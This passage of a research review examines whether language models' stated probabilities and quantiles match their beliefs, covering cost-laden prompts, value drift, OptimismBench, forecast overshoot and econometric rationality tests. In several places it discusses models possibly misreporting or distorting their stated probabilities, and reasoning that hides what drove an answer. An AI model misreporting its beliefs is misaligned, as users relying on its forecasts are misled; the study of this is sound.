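| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 | 16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10 | 22 |

The changes in Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1 look real, but the GPT-5 results depend on how the researchers calculated the variation between repeats. If they measured each answer's distance from the average for that case, two ordinary answers would differ by √2 times as much, or about 13 points with high reasoning and 16 with minimal, and the prompts with costs would have added nothing to that difference.

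The prompts also differed in their formatting examples. The plain prompt's example used probabilities of 50% and 50%, while the example in the prompt with costs used 30% for "no" and 70% for "yes". A model that moves its answer towards the example would answer the two prompts differently even if it ignored the costs.

The paper doesn't report the direction of the changes either, so it shows that changing the prompt this way can change a probability, but not that models give more cautious probabilities. It would be better to compare prompts in which a missed illness is worse than a false alarm with prompts in which a false alarm is worse, since both use the same example.

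### Severity in decisions

Experiments that vary the severity of an outcome have mostly measured models' choices. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), models could inspect for safety problems before going ahead with a task. Claude Opus 4.8 inspected in 96% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3 in 48%. Every model inspected more often when the potential harm was more severe. The probability of harm had a much weaker effect, changing inspection rates by at most 21 percentage points.

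Severity should affect a decision, so its influence on the models' choices would be an error only if it also changed their estimates of how likely the harm was. Probability also counted for more in the models' explanations than in their choices, so readers may not be able to tell from a model's written reasoning whether the stakes influenced its answer.

The effect of severity also varies between models. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) measured how personal details about patients changed models' choices about who should receive treatment. The details had a larger effect on GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 when the medical situation was less severe, and a slightly larger effect on DeepSeek V4 Flash when it was more severe.

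### The response-sampling study

The main evidence for a drift towards desirable values comes from Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*. They asked GPT-4 about 40 quantities, such as how many hours of TV a person watches in a day. In separate conversations, they asked for the average, the ideal, and the first number that came to mind. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers.

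For 24 of the 36 quantities with consistent results, the first number was on the ideal side of the average (p = 0.033). The researchers measured the shift on a scale where 0 is the average and 1 is the ideal. The last column of the table shows the shift, calculated with their formula from the figures they report.

| Quantity | Average | Ideal | First number | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of TV in a day | 3.36 | 1.85 | 3.25 | 0.07 |
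| Loads of laundry in a week | 2.06 | 3.15 | 4.1 | 1.87 |
| Percentage of students who cheat on an exam | 67.3 | 0 | 3.35 | 0.95 |
| Calories in a day | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.7 | 5.99 |
| Hours of sleep in a night | 7.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 | −14 |

(The paper's text gives a shift of 0.92 for TV, which doesn't match its own figures.)

GPT-4 seems to have written a small number whatever the question. It gave 3.7 for calories a day, which is nobody's ideal, and 25 of the 36 first numbers were between 2 and 4. A program that always wrote 3 would have landed on the ideal side of the average for 26 quantities, two more than GPT-4, because many of the questions concern bad habits, with an average well above 3 and an ideal of 0. So this part of the study provides almost no evidence of a pull towards the ideal.

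The poor sampling described earlier is a more likely explanation. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also traces this poor sampling to assistant training.

In the study's second, much better experiment, Sivaprasad and colleagues invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4 the weekly hours of 100 people, drawn from a bell curve with mean 45 and standard deviation 10. In one version, the prompt described glubbing as healthy and gave higher grades to people who did more of it. In another, less was better. GPT-4's first number averaged 46.7 when more was better and 36.5 when less was better, a gap of about one standard deviation. Without grades, its first numbers did not differ significantly from the averages it reported, and random grades produced no significant shift.

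Values therefore affected the first number. That shift isn't a misreport, because a "first number" isn't any particular statistic. When the researchers asked for the average of the supplied data, GPT-4's answers stayed close to the true average in all three versions, whether more glubbing was good or bad.

The team published a larger version, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025). According to their summary, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), the drift appeared across 500 concepts and 15 models, and grew with model size and assistant training. The growth with assistant training also fits the sampling explanation.

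In one case study from the larger version, GPT-4 acted as a doctor and recommended recovery times that tended to be shorter than average. A recommendation can reasonably depend on what is desirable, so the shorter times may reflect a decision rather than a distorted estimate. No independent team appears to have replicated the work.

### OptimismBench

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for a bias towards good outcomes in 16 models. They wrote 60 scenarios about matters such as exams, business and health. For each one they asked for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure. The two answers should add up to 100%. Their measure of bias is

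skew = success − (100 − failure).

If a model gives a start-up a 70% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure, the second figure implies a 60% chance of success, so the skew is 70 − 60 = +10. If it gives 70% and 15%, the skew is 70 − 85 = −15. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic.

| Model | Skew |
|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | +16.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +13.1 |
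| GPT-5.4 | +10.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.7 |

By this measure, 14 models were optimistic and only Opus and Sonnet were pessimistic, so the models have no common direction of drift.

However, the labels are misleading because the formula simplifies to success + failure − 100, so swapping the two answers leaves the skew unchanged. A model that overestimates whatever event it is asked about gets a positive skew, even if it has no preference for good outcomes. A model that gives an even bet a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of failure is optimistic, but its skew is zero.

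On average, GPT-5.4-mini gave success a probability of 57.3% and failure 55.8%, while Sonnet gave them 43.4% and 48.9%. Averaging each model's success figure with 100 minus its failure figure gives an implied chance of success of about 51% for GPT-5.4-mini and 47% for Sonnet. These implied chances differ by less than 4 points, but the models' skews differ by almost 21, mostly because GPT-5.4-mini gave high probabilities to both outcomes and Sonnet gave low ones.

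A non-zero skew is still evidence of a reporting problem, because two probabilities that don't add up to 100% can't both be faithful reports of one belief. When the scenario stated the probability, as in "the acceptance rate is 25%", all the models repeated it correctly. Making the user or the user's friend the subject of the scenario changed the results by less than 2 points in the two models tested, so sycophancy probably isn't the cause.

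Assistant training seems to have a large effect. Cho and Koshiyama compared base models with their chat versions. The chat version was less skewed in all five Qwen pairs, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and more skewed in all four Llama pairs, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. The two larger Llama base models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time, so their figures are less reliable.

OptimismBench tests models' probabilities for events, not their medians or means. A model might overstate both the chance that a job finishes within 100 days and the chance that it takes longer, yet give a sensible median when asked for one.

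In a small pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, the models rated how strongly they recommended acting and, separately, not acting. Six of them had skews between −13 and −69, which the paper describes as cautious. A skew of −69 means that the two ratings added up to 31 instead of 100. That model was reluctant to recommend either option, which doesn't necessarily mean it was cautious about acting. The pilot does show that asking for a recommendation can produce very different numbers from asking for a probability.

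### Risk estimates compared with experts'

A model that erred on the side of caution would overestimate risk. Two studies of cyberattacks compared models with human experts and found differences in opposite directions. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher probabilities than the experts that attackers with AI help would succeed in developing malware. Its estimates differed from those of one expert panel by 12.8 percentage points on average. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts simulated with language models resembled the more conservative human experts, and the researchers warned that the models' figures might understate the total risk.

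Neither study varied the stakes. The human experts may have been wrong, and a difference between a model and an expert could reflect different beliefs about cyberattacks.

### Worsening and improving evidence

Zeng and Zhang tested whether bad news moves a model's estimates more than good news. Using intensive-care records, they asked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to estimate the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. At 4,545 points in the patients' histories, they kept the previous risk estimate fixed and made the new breathing measurements worse or better by matched amounts. The table shows the average change in estimated risk, in percentage points.

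| Strength of the new evidence | Worsening | Improving |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.4 | −11.7 |
| Moderate | +30.9 | −18.7 |
| Strong | +45.2 | −25.6 |

Part of the gap comes from the limits of the scale, since a 30% risk can rise by 70 points but fall by only 30. When Zeng and Zhang divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction, worsening evidence still had a larger effect at moderate (by 0.06) and high strength (by 0.16), but improving evidence had a slightly larger effect when the evidence was subtle (by 0.03).

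This correction is also biased. Suppose the risk is 30%, and bad news multiplies the odds by five while good news divides them by five. The correct new risks are 68% and 8%. The rise covers 55% of the distance to 100%, and the fall covers 74% of the distance to 0%, so a rational forecaster would appear to respond more to good news. Below 50% risk, the correction is therefore biased against the effect that Zeng and Zhang found. Under strong evidence, they still found the effect in all four bands of prior risk, and it was by far the largest in the lowest band.

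The matched measurements may still not have been equally informative. A large fall in blood oxygen may be stronger evidence that a patient will need a ventilator than an equally large rise is evidence that the patient won't. In that case, some asymmetry would be correct.

Qwen3-8B, the model that produced the asymmetry result, was also barely better than chance at ranking patients by risk, scoring 0.545 where guessing gives 0.5. The result appears to come from this model alone, though Zeng and Zhang tested eight models in another part of the study.

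The study varied the evidence but not the consequences of an error, so it provides no direct evidence that stakes shift an estimate. Its results could come from a model that overreacts to bad news in its belief or from one that exaggerates its report.

### Costs inferred from decisions

A model may treat some errors as worse than others even when the prompt doesn't mention their consequences. In their second paper, Yamin and colleagues inferred these weights from the models' answers. They asked for the probability of a condition in one conversation and, in another, whether the model would diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They then looked for the weights that best explained the decisions, assuming that the model usually chooses the option with the lowest expected loss but sometimes deviates at random.

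The weights inferred for missed illnesses and false alarms matched between 61% and 82% of decisions, depending on the model. The weights that the models gave when asked matched far fewer, so asking a model how cautious it is being is a poor way to find out. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the inferred weights matched 82% of decisions, while the weights in its own general account matched only 24%. The models also tended to exaggerate how much worse they considered a missed illness than a false alarm.

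Inferring how a model weighs errors from its diagnoses requires an assumption about how its stated probabilities relate to its beliefs. Leaving deferral aside, a model that considers a missed illness four times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose when the probability exceeds 20%. But a model that weighs the errors equally, and writes 20% when it believes 50%, would also diagnose when its stated probability exceeds 20%. Yamin and colleagues found that adding random noise to the stated probabilities hardly changed the inferred weights. But random noise averages out, so this result doesn't rule out that a model consistently understates its probabilities.

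Their first paper tested whether stated probabilities capture everything behind a decision. If they do, a model's decision shouldn't help predict whether the patient is ill once the stated probability is known. It did help in all 16 combinations of model and medical area, so the decisions reflected information that the stated probabilities left out. Adding the decision reduced squared prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5% to 6% for the other models.

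This test can't detect uniform caution, though. A model that always reported half the probability it believed would pass, because its reports would carry the same information as its beliefs.

A similar test in the second paper suggests that stated costs can distort a report without changing the belief. The researchers compared probabilities from prompts with and without listed costs. If the costs had changed the models' beliefs, the probabilities from the prompts with costs should have been a better guide to decisions made under those costs. They were a worse guide for both versions of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek-R1, and a slightly better one for Llama 4 Scout. The different formatting examples may also have contributed to this result.

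### Separating the three explanations

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses a design that could separate the three explanations more clearly. For each of 500 cases per subject area, models gave probabilities and made decisions under three equivalent descriptions of the stakes. These were a probability above which the model should act (such as 33%), a statement that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, and a bet at two-to-one odds. All three call for the same action, so any difference in a model's decisions between them comes from the wording, not the stakes.

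A similar design would work for the building job. Suppose a model's stated median rises from 100 to 196 days when underestimates become three times as costly. The researcher could then keep those costs in the prompt and offer the model an even-money bet on whether the job will finish within 100 days. If the model clearly prefers to bet that it won't, its belief has shifted. If it still considers the bet fair, its belief is unchanged, and the 196 days it gave is not its median.

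Changing the cost ratio would show whether a model is shifting its report or making a decision. A model that gives a planning number should answer 360 when underestimates cost nine times as much as overestimates, and 51 when overestimates cost three times as much as underestimates. A model that adds a fixed safety margin would answer 196 in both cases.

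## Quantile forecasts scored against outcomes

Researchers can also compare a model's quantiles with what happened. If a model gives percentiles for a thousand quantities, researchers can see which percentiles tend to be too high or too low, and how much the errors worsen the model's score. Such studies have found enormous errors in some forecasts and good calibration in others. They provide much less evidence on whether a model reported what it believed.

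### Splitting CRPS by quantile

CRPS combines the pinball loss at every quantile level, so a few quantiles are enough to approximate it. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a benchmark for time-series models, uses nine levels, from the 10th percentile to the 90th. The loss at each level shows which part of a forecast is failing.

The table does this for a forecaster who holds the lognormal belief about the building job and reports it faithfully.

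| Percentile | Forecast (days) | Loss if the job takes 80 days | Loss if it takes 900 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 28 | 5 | 87 |
| 25th | 51 | 7 | 212 |
| 50th | 100 | 10 | 400 |
| 75th | 196 | 29 | 528 |
| 90th | 360 | 28 | 486 |

For an 80-day job, most of the loss comes from the two highest percentiles, although both are correct. A single outcome can't show that a quantile is wrong, so researchers have to average over many forecasts. Raising the 90th percentile to 900 days would add 54 to the loss on an 80-day job and remove 486 from the loss on a 900-day job. If every job took either 80 or 900 days, the higher forecast would reduce the average loss only if more than one job in ten took 900 days.

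Each day of overestimate adds little to the loss at the 90th percentile, but an overestimate can be any size. On an 80-day job, a 90th percentile of 36,000 days would add 3,592, about 45 times the loss for all five percentiles in the table. A few such forecasts can determine a model's average loss. Large quantities also dominate the average, because CRPS has the same units as the quantity being forecast. *Zeus* (2026), a paper on a time-series model, avoids this by dividing the total loss by the total size of the outcomes.

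### The Forecasting Research Institute study

In May 2026, Merrill and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute reported that more capable models can make worse forecasts. They tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, so the results don't cover the newest models. They asked for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles and calculated CRPS by interpolating linearly between them.

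They then compared each model's average CRPS with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The rank correlation between the two would be +1 if the more capable model always forecast better, and −1 if it always forecast worse.

The first questions came from FreeCiv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. The researchers had AI players compete, froze each game partway through, and gave the models a report of about 350 lines on its state. The models then forecast quantities such as a civilisation's treasury or number of cities at seven later points. Across the 28 models compared, the correlation between capability and accuracy fell from +0.67 at the shortest horizon to −0.42 at the longest.

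Four of the six quantities often fell during a game. The treasury, for example, dropped more than 40% from its peak in 91% of games. For these four, the correlation at the 90th percentile went from +0.78 to −0.57, while the correlation at the 10th percentile stayed roughly flat. The other two quantities, technologies and overall score, rarely or never fell, and more capable models still forecast them slightly better at the longest horizon.

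This split between the quantities is suggestive, but only the treasury result is statistically significant on its own. The paper puts the chance of such a neat split at 1 in 64, but says in an appendix that the true chance is higher because all six forecasts depend on the same games.

### Accelerating growth that stops

To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public health measure reduced transmission. They gave the models the first 60 days of each series as unlabelled numbers, and the measure came at least ten days later. In a control experiment, the series grew linearly before a similar drop.

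| Data | Time ahead | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | Up to 210 days | −0.62 |
| Linear growth, then a drop | Up to 210 days | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases, 60 countries | Up to 210 days | −0.54 |
| US house prices, 19 cities | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Hyperinflation, 12 episodes | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
| US measles cases | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| US measles cases | 16 weeks | −0.42 |

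A sudden drop therefore makes capable models worse only if the growth before it accelerates. Extending an exponential curve past the drop produces an error that keeps multiplying, while the error from extending a straight line is limited.

The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because they knew the trends had broken, so these results don't show how often the problem occurs. The outcomes also aren't independent. Suppose a forecaster in December 2005 gave a national housing crash a 5% chance. The forecaster may have had good reason to believe that and may have reported it faithfully, but the crash would have made the forecasts for most of the 19 cities look far too high at once.

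The reversal also appeared in the measles data, which are better evidence because they include every usable season in each state from 1928 to 1962 (1,339 series). It did not appear for influenza, whose outbreaks overshoot less (+0.14 in modern data).

### Usually too low, sometimes absurdly high

The stated 90th percentiles were too low, judged by the share of outcomes that fell below them. That share should have been 90%, but it was only 61% in the games at the longest horizon and 21% for measles at 16 weeks. More capable models came closer to 90% (rank correlations of 0.53 and 0.54).

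Pinball loss gives the opposite ranking because it measures the size of each error. At the 90th percentile, each unit of underestimate adds nine times as much loss as a unit of overestimate. Since 79% of measles outcomes were above the stated percentile, overestimates would account for most of the loss only if they were, on average, more than about 34 times as large as the underestimates.

Errors of that size did occur. Some of the best models had an average CRPS of around 400 measles cases, while o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Grok 4.1 had averages above 100,000. A model could add about 24,000 to its average by giving a 90th percentile of a billion cases for one of the 1,339 series.

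Merrill and colleagues argue that capable models raise the upper tail of their forecasts, which improves their scores in rare severe outbreaks and worsens them in the many mild ones. This doesn't fit the measles forecasts well, because most outcomes were above the stated 90th percentile. It seems more likely that most of these percentiles were too low and a minority were far too high, and that the very high ones hurt capable models' scores the most.

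The overshoot doesn't look like caution either. A cautious model would overestimate infections but underestimate a treasury or house prices. In this study, more capable models extended the growth upwards whether growth was good or bad. A cautious model would also have lowered its 10th percentile to allow for a crash, but in the games and the measles data, the share of outcomes below that percentile had no clear relationship with capability.

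### Model size and assistant training

The 29 models differ in many ways besides capability, so Merrill and colleagues also compared four versions of Llama 3.1, a model family from 2024. They tested the base and assistant versions at two sizes, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The models continued 100 epidemic series and 100 linear ones as plain numbers, ten times each, and the researchers calculated CRPS from these samples instead of from stated percentiles.

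The table shows the error 210 days ahead. The trimmed averages leave out the highest and lowest 10% of series.

| Model | Epidemics, median | Epidemics, trimmed average | Linear series, trimmed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 190 | 3,100 | 6.0 |
| 70B assistant | 230 | 1.1 million | 7.3 |
| 405B base | 680 | 67,000 | 5.8 |
| 405B assistant | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10^16 | 5.8 |

Both size and assistant training made the epidemic forecasts worse. In the smaller model, assistant training hardly changed the error on the typical series but multiplied it by ten or more in 41% of series. In the larger model, that share was 63%, and the median error rose 34-fold. None of the simulated populations had more than a million people, though the models weren't given this limit.

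This is the study's best evidence on whether the models misreported their beliefs. Since no one asked the Llama models for a percentile, they can't have overshot by misunderstanding the term or by adding a margin to a stated number. Their samples were still far too high, which suggests that their beliefs were wrong. The evidence is indirect, because a model's samples can differ from its beliefs and newer models may fail for other reasons.

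### Knowing about the crisis

Telling the models what the numbers represented sometimes helped. With the country and start date in the prompt, the COVID-19 correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39, so more capable models forecast better again. The housing correlation rose by 0.86. Naming the country made no difference for hyperinflation, although four models, when asked directly about the 12 episodes, correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers.

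In its forecast for Brazil in the late 1980s, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise prices but followed the trend anyway. Its medians were about seven million times too high.

That could reflect a wrong belief or an unfaithful report. The model's median should have followed the trend if it thought a reform had a 10% chance, and should have been far lower if it thought a reform was more likely than not. Mentioning a possibility doesn't show how likely the model thought it was, so the researchers would also have had to ask for the probability of a reform.

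### Yes-or-no scoring

More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about the same games, such as whether a treasury would be larger at a later turn. Merrill and colleagues scored the answers with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between capability and performance was +0.45.

The type of question didn't cause the reversal. For the four quantities that often fell, the researchers used the five percentiles to calculate the probability of exceeding the median outcome. Scored this way, the forecasts had a correlation of +0.50 with capability, while the CRPS of the same forecasts had a correlation of −0.51.

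The building job shows why. The percentiles in the first table of this section give a 24.6% chance that the job takes more than 200 days. Raising the 90th percentile from 360 to 36,000 days changes that chance to 25.0%. If the job takes 80 days, the Brier score rises only from 0.061 to 0.062, but the pinball loss at the 90th percentile rises from 28 to 3,592.

CRPS is the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. For measles, the researchers scored forecasts at nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes, and more capable models had better Brier scores at all of them. The reversal probably comes from higher thresholds, which measles cases rarely reached. Errors there hardly matter to a hospital asking whether cases will exceed its capacity, but they matter a great deal to one that orders supplies according to the forecast's 90th percentile.

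### Estimates of population averages

Models can also be overconfident about quantities that already exist. In OpenEstimate, Renda and colleagues compared models' distributions for averages in surveys and databases with estimates from five random records, such as five patients or job adverts. They conclude that a model's distribution is about as informative as five data points.

The CRPS results are less favourable. In the table, a figure above 1 means the model did worse than the five records.

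| Model | Companies | Health | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.01 | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| o3-mini | 0.99 | 1.35 | 3.17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.04 | 1.65 | 2.50 |
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.86 | 3.31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.13 | 2.76 | 4.56 |

Only o3-mini on companies did better, and only slightly. Still, combining o4-mini's distribution with the five records gave a better estimate than the records alone about 70% of the time in each subject area.

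The researchers also scored the mean of each distribution by its absolute error, although the median minimizes expected absolute error. For a skewed quantity such as company funding, a model could score worse because they used its mean instead of its median. CRPS avoids this problem because it scores the whole distribution. One of their prompts asked for a "Best guess (mean)" but described it as the most likely value, which is the mode.

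If the forecasts had been calibrated, a quarter of the true values would have fallen in the lowest quarter of their predicted distributions. More than a quarter did, so the models tended to overestimate. Their distributions were too narrow for companies and health but too wide for jobs. The jobs distributions could be too wide because the models faithfully reported the spread they expected in individual salaries instead of their uncertainty about the average, even though the prompt warned against this.

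### Reasoning effort and 95% intervals

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, found much worse overconfidence. They asked eleven models 400 questions about health, personality and jobs, such as what percentage of people in Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness. Each answer included an estimate and a 95% interval. The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort.

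More reasoning made the intervals wider relative to the estimates but didn't significantly improve coverage. Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained 42.6% of the true values, while Claude Haiku 4.5's contained only 9.5%. Some comparisons between effort levels are unreliable because the models answered different questions. For example, DeepSeek's reasoning model ran out of tokens at low effort and gave no usable answer to 89% of the questions.

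The prompt wording may explain some of the low coverage. An example prompt asked for a "95% confidence interval", which in a survey usually means the margin of error from interviewing a limited number of people. If 20% of 500 people give an answer, that margin is about 3.5 percentage points either way. A model with little information about conscientiousness in Germany should have given a much wider range to express its own uncertainty. It may have reported the survey's margin of error instead, but we can't tell from the outcomes which of the two its range was meant to represent.

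For one set of US health questions, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. Renda and colleagues found overestimates using the same national survey, so models don't err in a consistent direction even on one data source. The two studies asked about different groups and measures, which may explain the difference.

### Results from late 2026

The newest study, Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), found much better calibration. Vivalt gave models the published plans for economics studies, most of them randomised trials, and asked them to forecast the results. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The results came out after the models' training data ended, and the models had no web access.

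For each effect, the prompt asked for a mean and several quantiles. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile should have contained 80% of the results. For GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, it contained 74.7% to 82.9%. Only GPT-5.1, at 65.3%, was significantly below 80%. The models also gave wider ranges for effects that proved harder to predict.

This looks very different from the 61.5% to 79.1% coverage that Qin and Andriushchenko found for 90% intervals. Newer models and maximum reasoning effort may explain part of the difference, but Claude Opus 4.6 was in both studies, so the questions probably matter too. The prompt included an instruction to allow for uncertainty about the effect and for random variation between samples. For GPT-6 Astra, random variation accounted for about 39% of the squared error on the questions with enough data to calculate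 it. A model can estimate the amount of random variation from a trial's planned size without knowing whether the treatment works.

Coverage can be good even when individual percentiles are wrong. If 20% of results fell below the forecast 10th percentile and none above the 90th, coverage would be exactly 80%, but both percentiles would be too high.

The answers depended on the requested statistic. If a policymaker picked the top 10% of effects by their 90th percentile instead of their mean, between 21% and 40% of the choices would change, depending on the model. The ranking would stay the same if a model ignored the requested statistic or added the same margin to every mean. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the models report the statistic faithfully.

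### Metaculus FutureEval

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments for AI bots under the name FutureEval. On numeric questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, each bot submits a full probability distribution. Many of the bots use language models with news searches and code. GreeneiBot2 won in spring 2026, and its developer says it builds its distributions from percentiles and combines several runs.

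In its analysis of that tournament, Metaculus compared a team of the best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. The bots scored 3.47 points above the professionals on 21 numeric questions, after scoring 23.2 points below them in the second quarter of 2025. They were still behind on yes-or-no questions (by 2.51) and multiple-choice questions (by 5.02). Metaculus gives no confidence interval for the numeric result and warns against relying on such small samples. Across all 99 shared questions, the bots were 1.25 points behind, well within the margin of error.

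The numeric score measures a whole system rather than a model's ability to report a percentile. Converting percentiles into a curve can add or remove errors, and so can combining forecasts. Metaculus averages the distributions within each team, so the combined distribution is wider when the bots disagree. If two bots submit bell curves with a standard deviation of 10, centred on 90 and 130, the average has a standard deviation of about 22. A team of overconfident bots could therefore produce a well-calibrated forecast.

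The result is also compatible with the overshoot in the Forecasting Research Institute study. FutureEval compares log scores, which depend on how much probability density a forecast puts at the outcome. If a job takes 80 days, and the forecaster's 25th percentile was 51 days and median was 100, the log score depends on the slope of the cumulative curve between those two points. Raising the 90th percentile to 36,000 days wouldn't change the log score, but it would make the CRPS much worse.

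### Benchmarks that ask only for a median

Long lists of quantiles can also cause practical problems. *WHATIF-BENCH* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts for simulated data centres, power grids, roads and water networks. The specialised time-series models gave nine quantiles for each time step, but the language models gave only a median. When asked for many quantiles, the language models exceeded the output limit and made formatting errors. Nine quantiles for each of up to 864 time steps would mean as many as 7,776 numbers, so these failures don't show that the models misunderstood quantiles.

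The researchers scored each median at the 0.5 level only. This gives the same loss as entering the number at all nine levels, which is how *LiveHouse-TS* handles single-number forecasts. Both methods score the model as if it were certain. Specialised models can score better by expressing uncertainty. For example, t0-gamma had 64.5% less error than a simple baseline when scored on its quantiles and 58.4% less when scored on its median.

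Claude Opus 4.8 (72.5%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (70.0%) still outperformed every specialised model. This shows that they were accurate, but not that their answers were medians. A model that gave the most likely value instead of the median would get almost the same score if its distributions were narrow or symmetric.

*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) avoids the formatting problem by sampling ten forecasts per question and calculating CRPS from them. The three language models it scored this way did better than three specialised ones. This method tests the distribution of a model's answers, not whether the model can state a quantile.

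### Scoring the belief as well as the report

With enough independent questions, outcomes can show that a model's percentiles are miscalibrated, but not whether the error is in the model's beliefs or in how it reports them, as with Models A and B in the first section.

A better test would take the percentiles a model states on request and those calculated from its repeated single forecasts on the same questions, and score both against outcomes. If 90% of outcomes fell below the calculated 90th percentiles but only 61% fell below the stated ones, the model would be losing information when it writes the percentile. If the figure were 61% for both, a wrong belief would be the more likely explanation, unless the repeated forecasts also varied too little.

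Epstein and colleagues came close to testing whether a model's stated percentiles match its own samples. In FermiEval, they compared stated intervals with token probabilities, but only for one older model. The Forecasting Research Institute study scored percentiles stated by the models in its main panel and numbers sampled from the Llama models, so it can't show whether any one model's stated percentiles matched its own samples.

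## Inferring the reported statistic from a record of forecasts

With enough forecasts and outcomes, a researcher can use the errors to infer which statistic the forecasts most resemble. Economists developed methods for this because surveys rarely tell forecasters which statistic to report. The methods don't require access to the forecaster's predictive distribution, but they assume it was correct.

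### Counting outcomes

The simplest method is to count how many outcomes fall below the forecasts. The table shows the expected shares for a model with correct lognormal beliefs, where σ is the log standard deviation. The last row gives the number of forecasts needed for an 80% chance of detecting that supposed medians are really means.

| Statistic reported | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
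| Mode | 40% | 31% | 16% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Mean | 55% | 60% | 69% |
| Forecasts needed | 790 | 200 | 50 |

Suppose a model gives "medians" for 200 building jobs like the one in the first section, and 138 jobs finish sooner than forecast. If the medians were right, about 100 jobs should finish sooner, with a standard error of 7. The count of 138 is more than five standard errors too high, and it matches the 69% expected if the model had reported means.

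That standard error is correct only if the jobs are independent. If a shortage of builders delays many of them at once, 200 jobs provide much less evidence. A correlation of 0.05 between every pair of results would more than triple the standard error, and 138 would then be only 1.6 standard errors above 100.

A biased belief can also produce the same count, just as Models A and B in the first section gave the same answer. A model that reports the mean of the correct distribution writes 165 for every job, and so does a model that reports the median, as asked, but wrongly estimates it to be 165.

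Varying σ helps here, as it does with stated distributions. The table compares a model that reports means with one that reports medians but always overestimates job durations by 65%.

| Share of outcomes below the forecast | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of a correct belief | 55% | 60% | 69% |
| Median of a belief that is 65% too high | 98% | 84% | 69% |

The two explanations now make different predictions. A bias that grew with σ at just the right rate would still make the forecasts look like means, but that would be an odd coincidence.

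### Estimating the implied loss

Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, asked which loss function would make a series of forecasts *rational*, meaning that the forecaster made the best use of the available information. Their family of loss functions has an asymmetry parameter α between 0 and 1. If the forecast misses by e, the loss is

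- α|e|^p for an underestimate,
- (1 − α)|e|^p for an overestimate.

With p = 1 this is pinball loss, and the simplest estimate of α is the share of outcomes below the forecasts. Of the 200 jobs, 138 finished earlier than forecast, so the estimate is 0.69, as if the loss weighted underestimates 2.2 times as heavily as overestimates. With p = 2, the estimate is the share of the total absolute error that comes from overestimates, and 0.5 corresponds to the mean.

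A single estimate of α can't show whether the forecaster was rational, because some value will always fit. The full test adds variables the forecaster knew at the time, such as the latest outcome. Each variable implies its own value of α. If these values differ by more than chance would explain, no loss function in the family makes the forecasts rational.

Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, applied the method with p = 2 to 108 professional forecasters of US output growth. Ninety of them had forecast too little growth on average. When the test assumed symmetric loss, it rejected rationality at the 5% level for between 19 and 56 forecasters, depending on the added variables. When it allowed asymmetric loss, it rejected rationality for none of the forecasters with four of the seven sets of variables, and for close to 5% of them with most of the other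 sets. Most estimates of α were between 0.3 and 0.5. An α of 0.4 means that the loss from an overestimate is one and a half times the loss from an underestimate of the same size.

This makes asymmetric loss a possible explanation, but it doesn't rule out biased beliefs. Many of the forecasters had short records, and Elliott and colleagues warn that the test has little power to detect poor use of information in such records. They also show that a biased belief and an asymmetric loss can cancel out in the standard tests. In the building example, a model that believes the median is 61 days but reports its mean would write 100. Half the jobs would finish sooner, so the count would make the model look like an accurate reporter of medians.

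### Estimating the statistic instead

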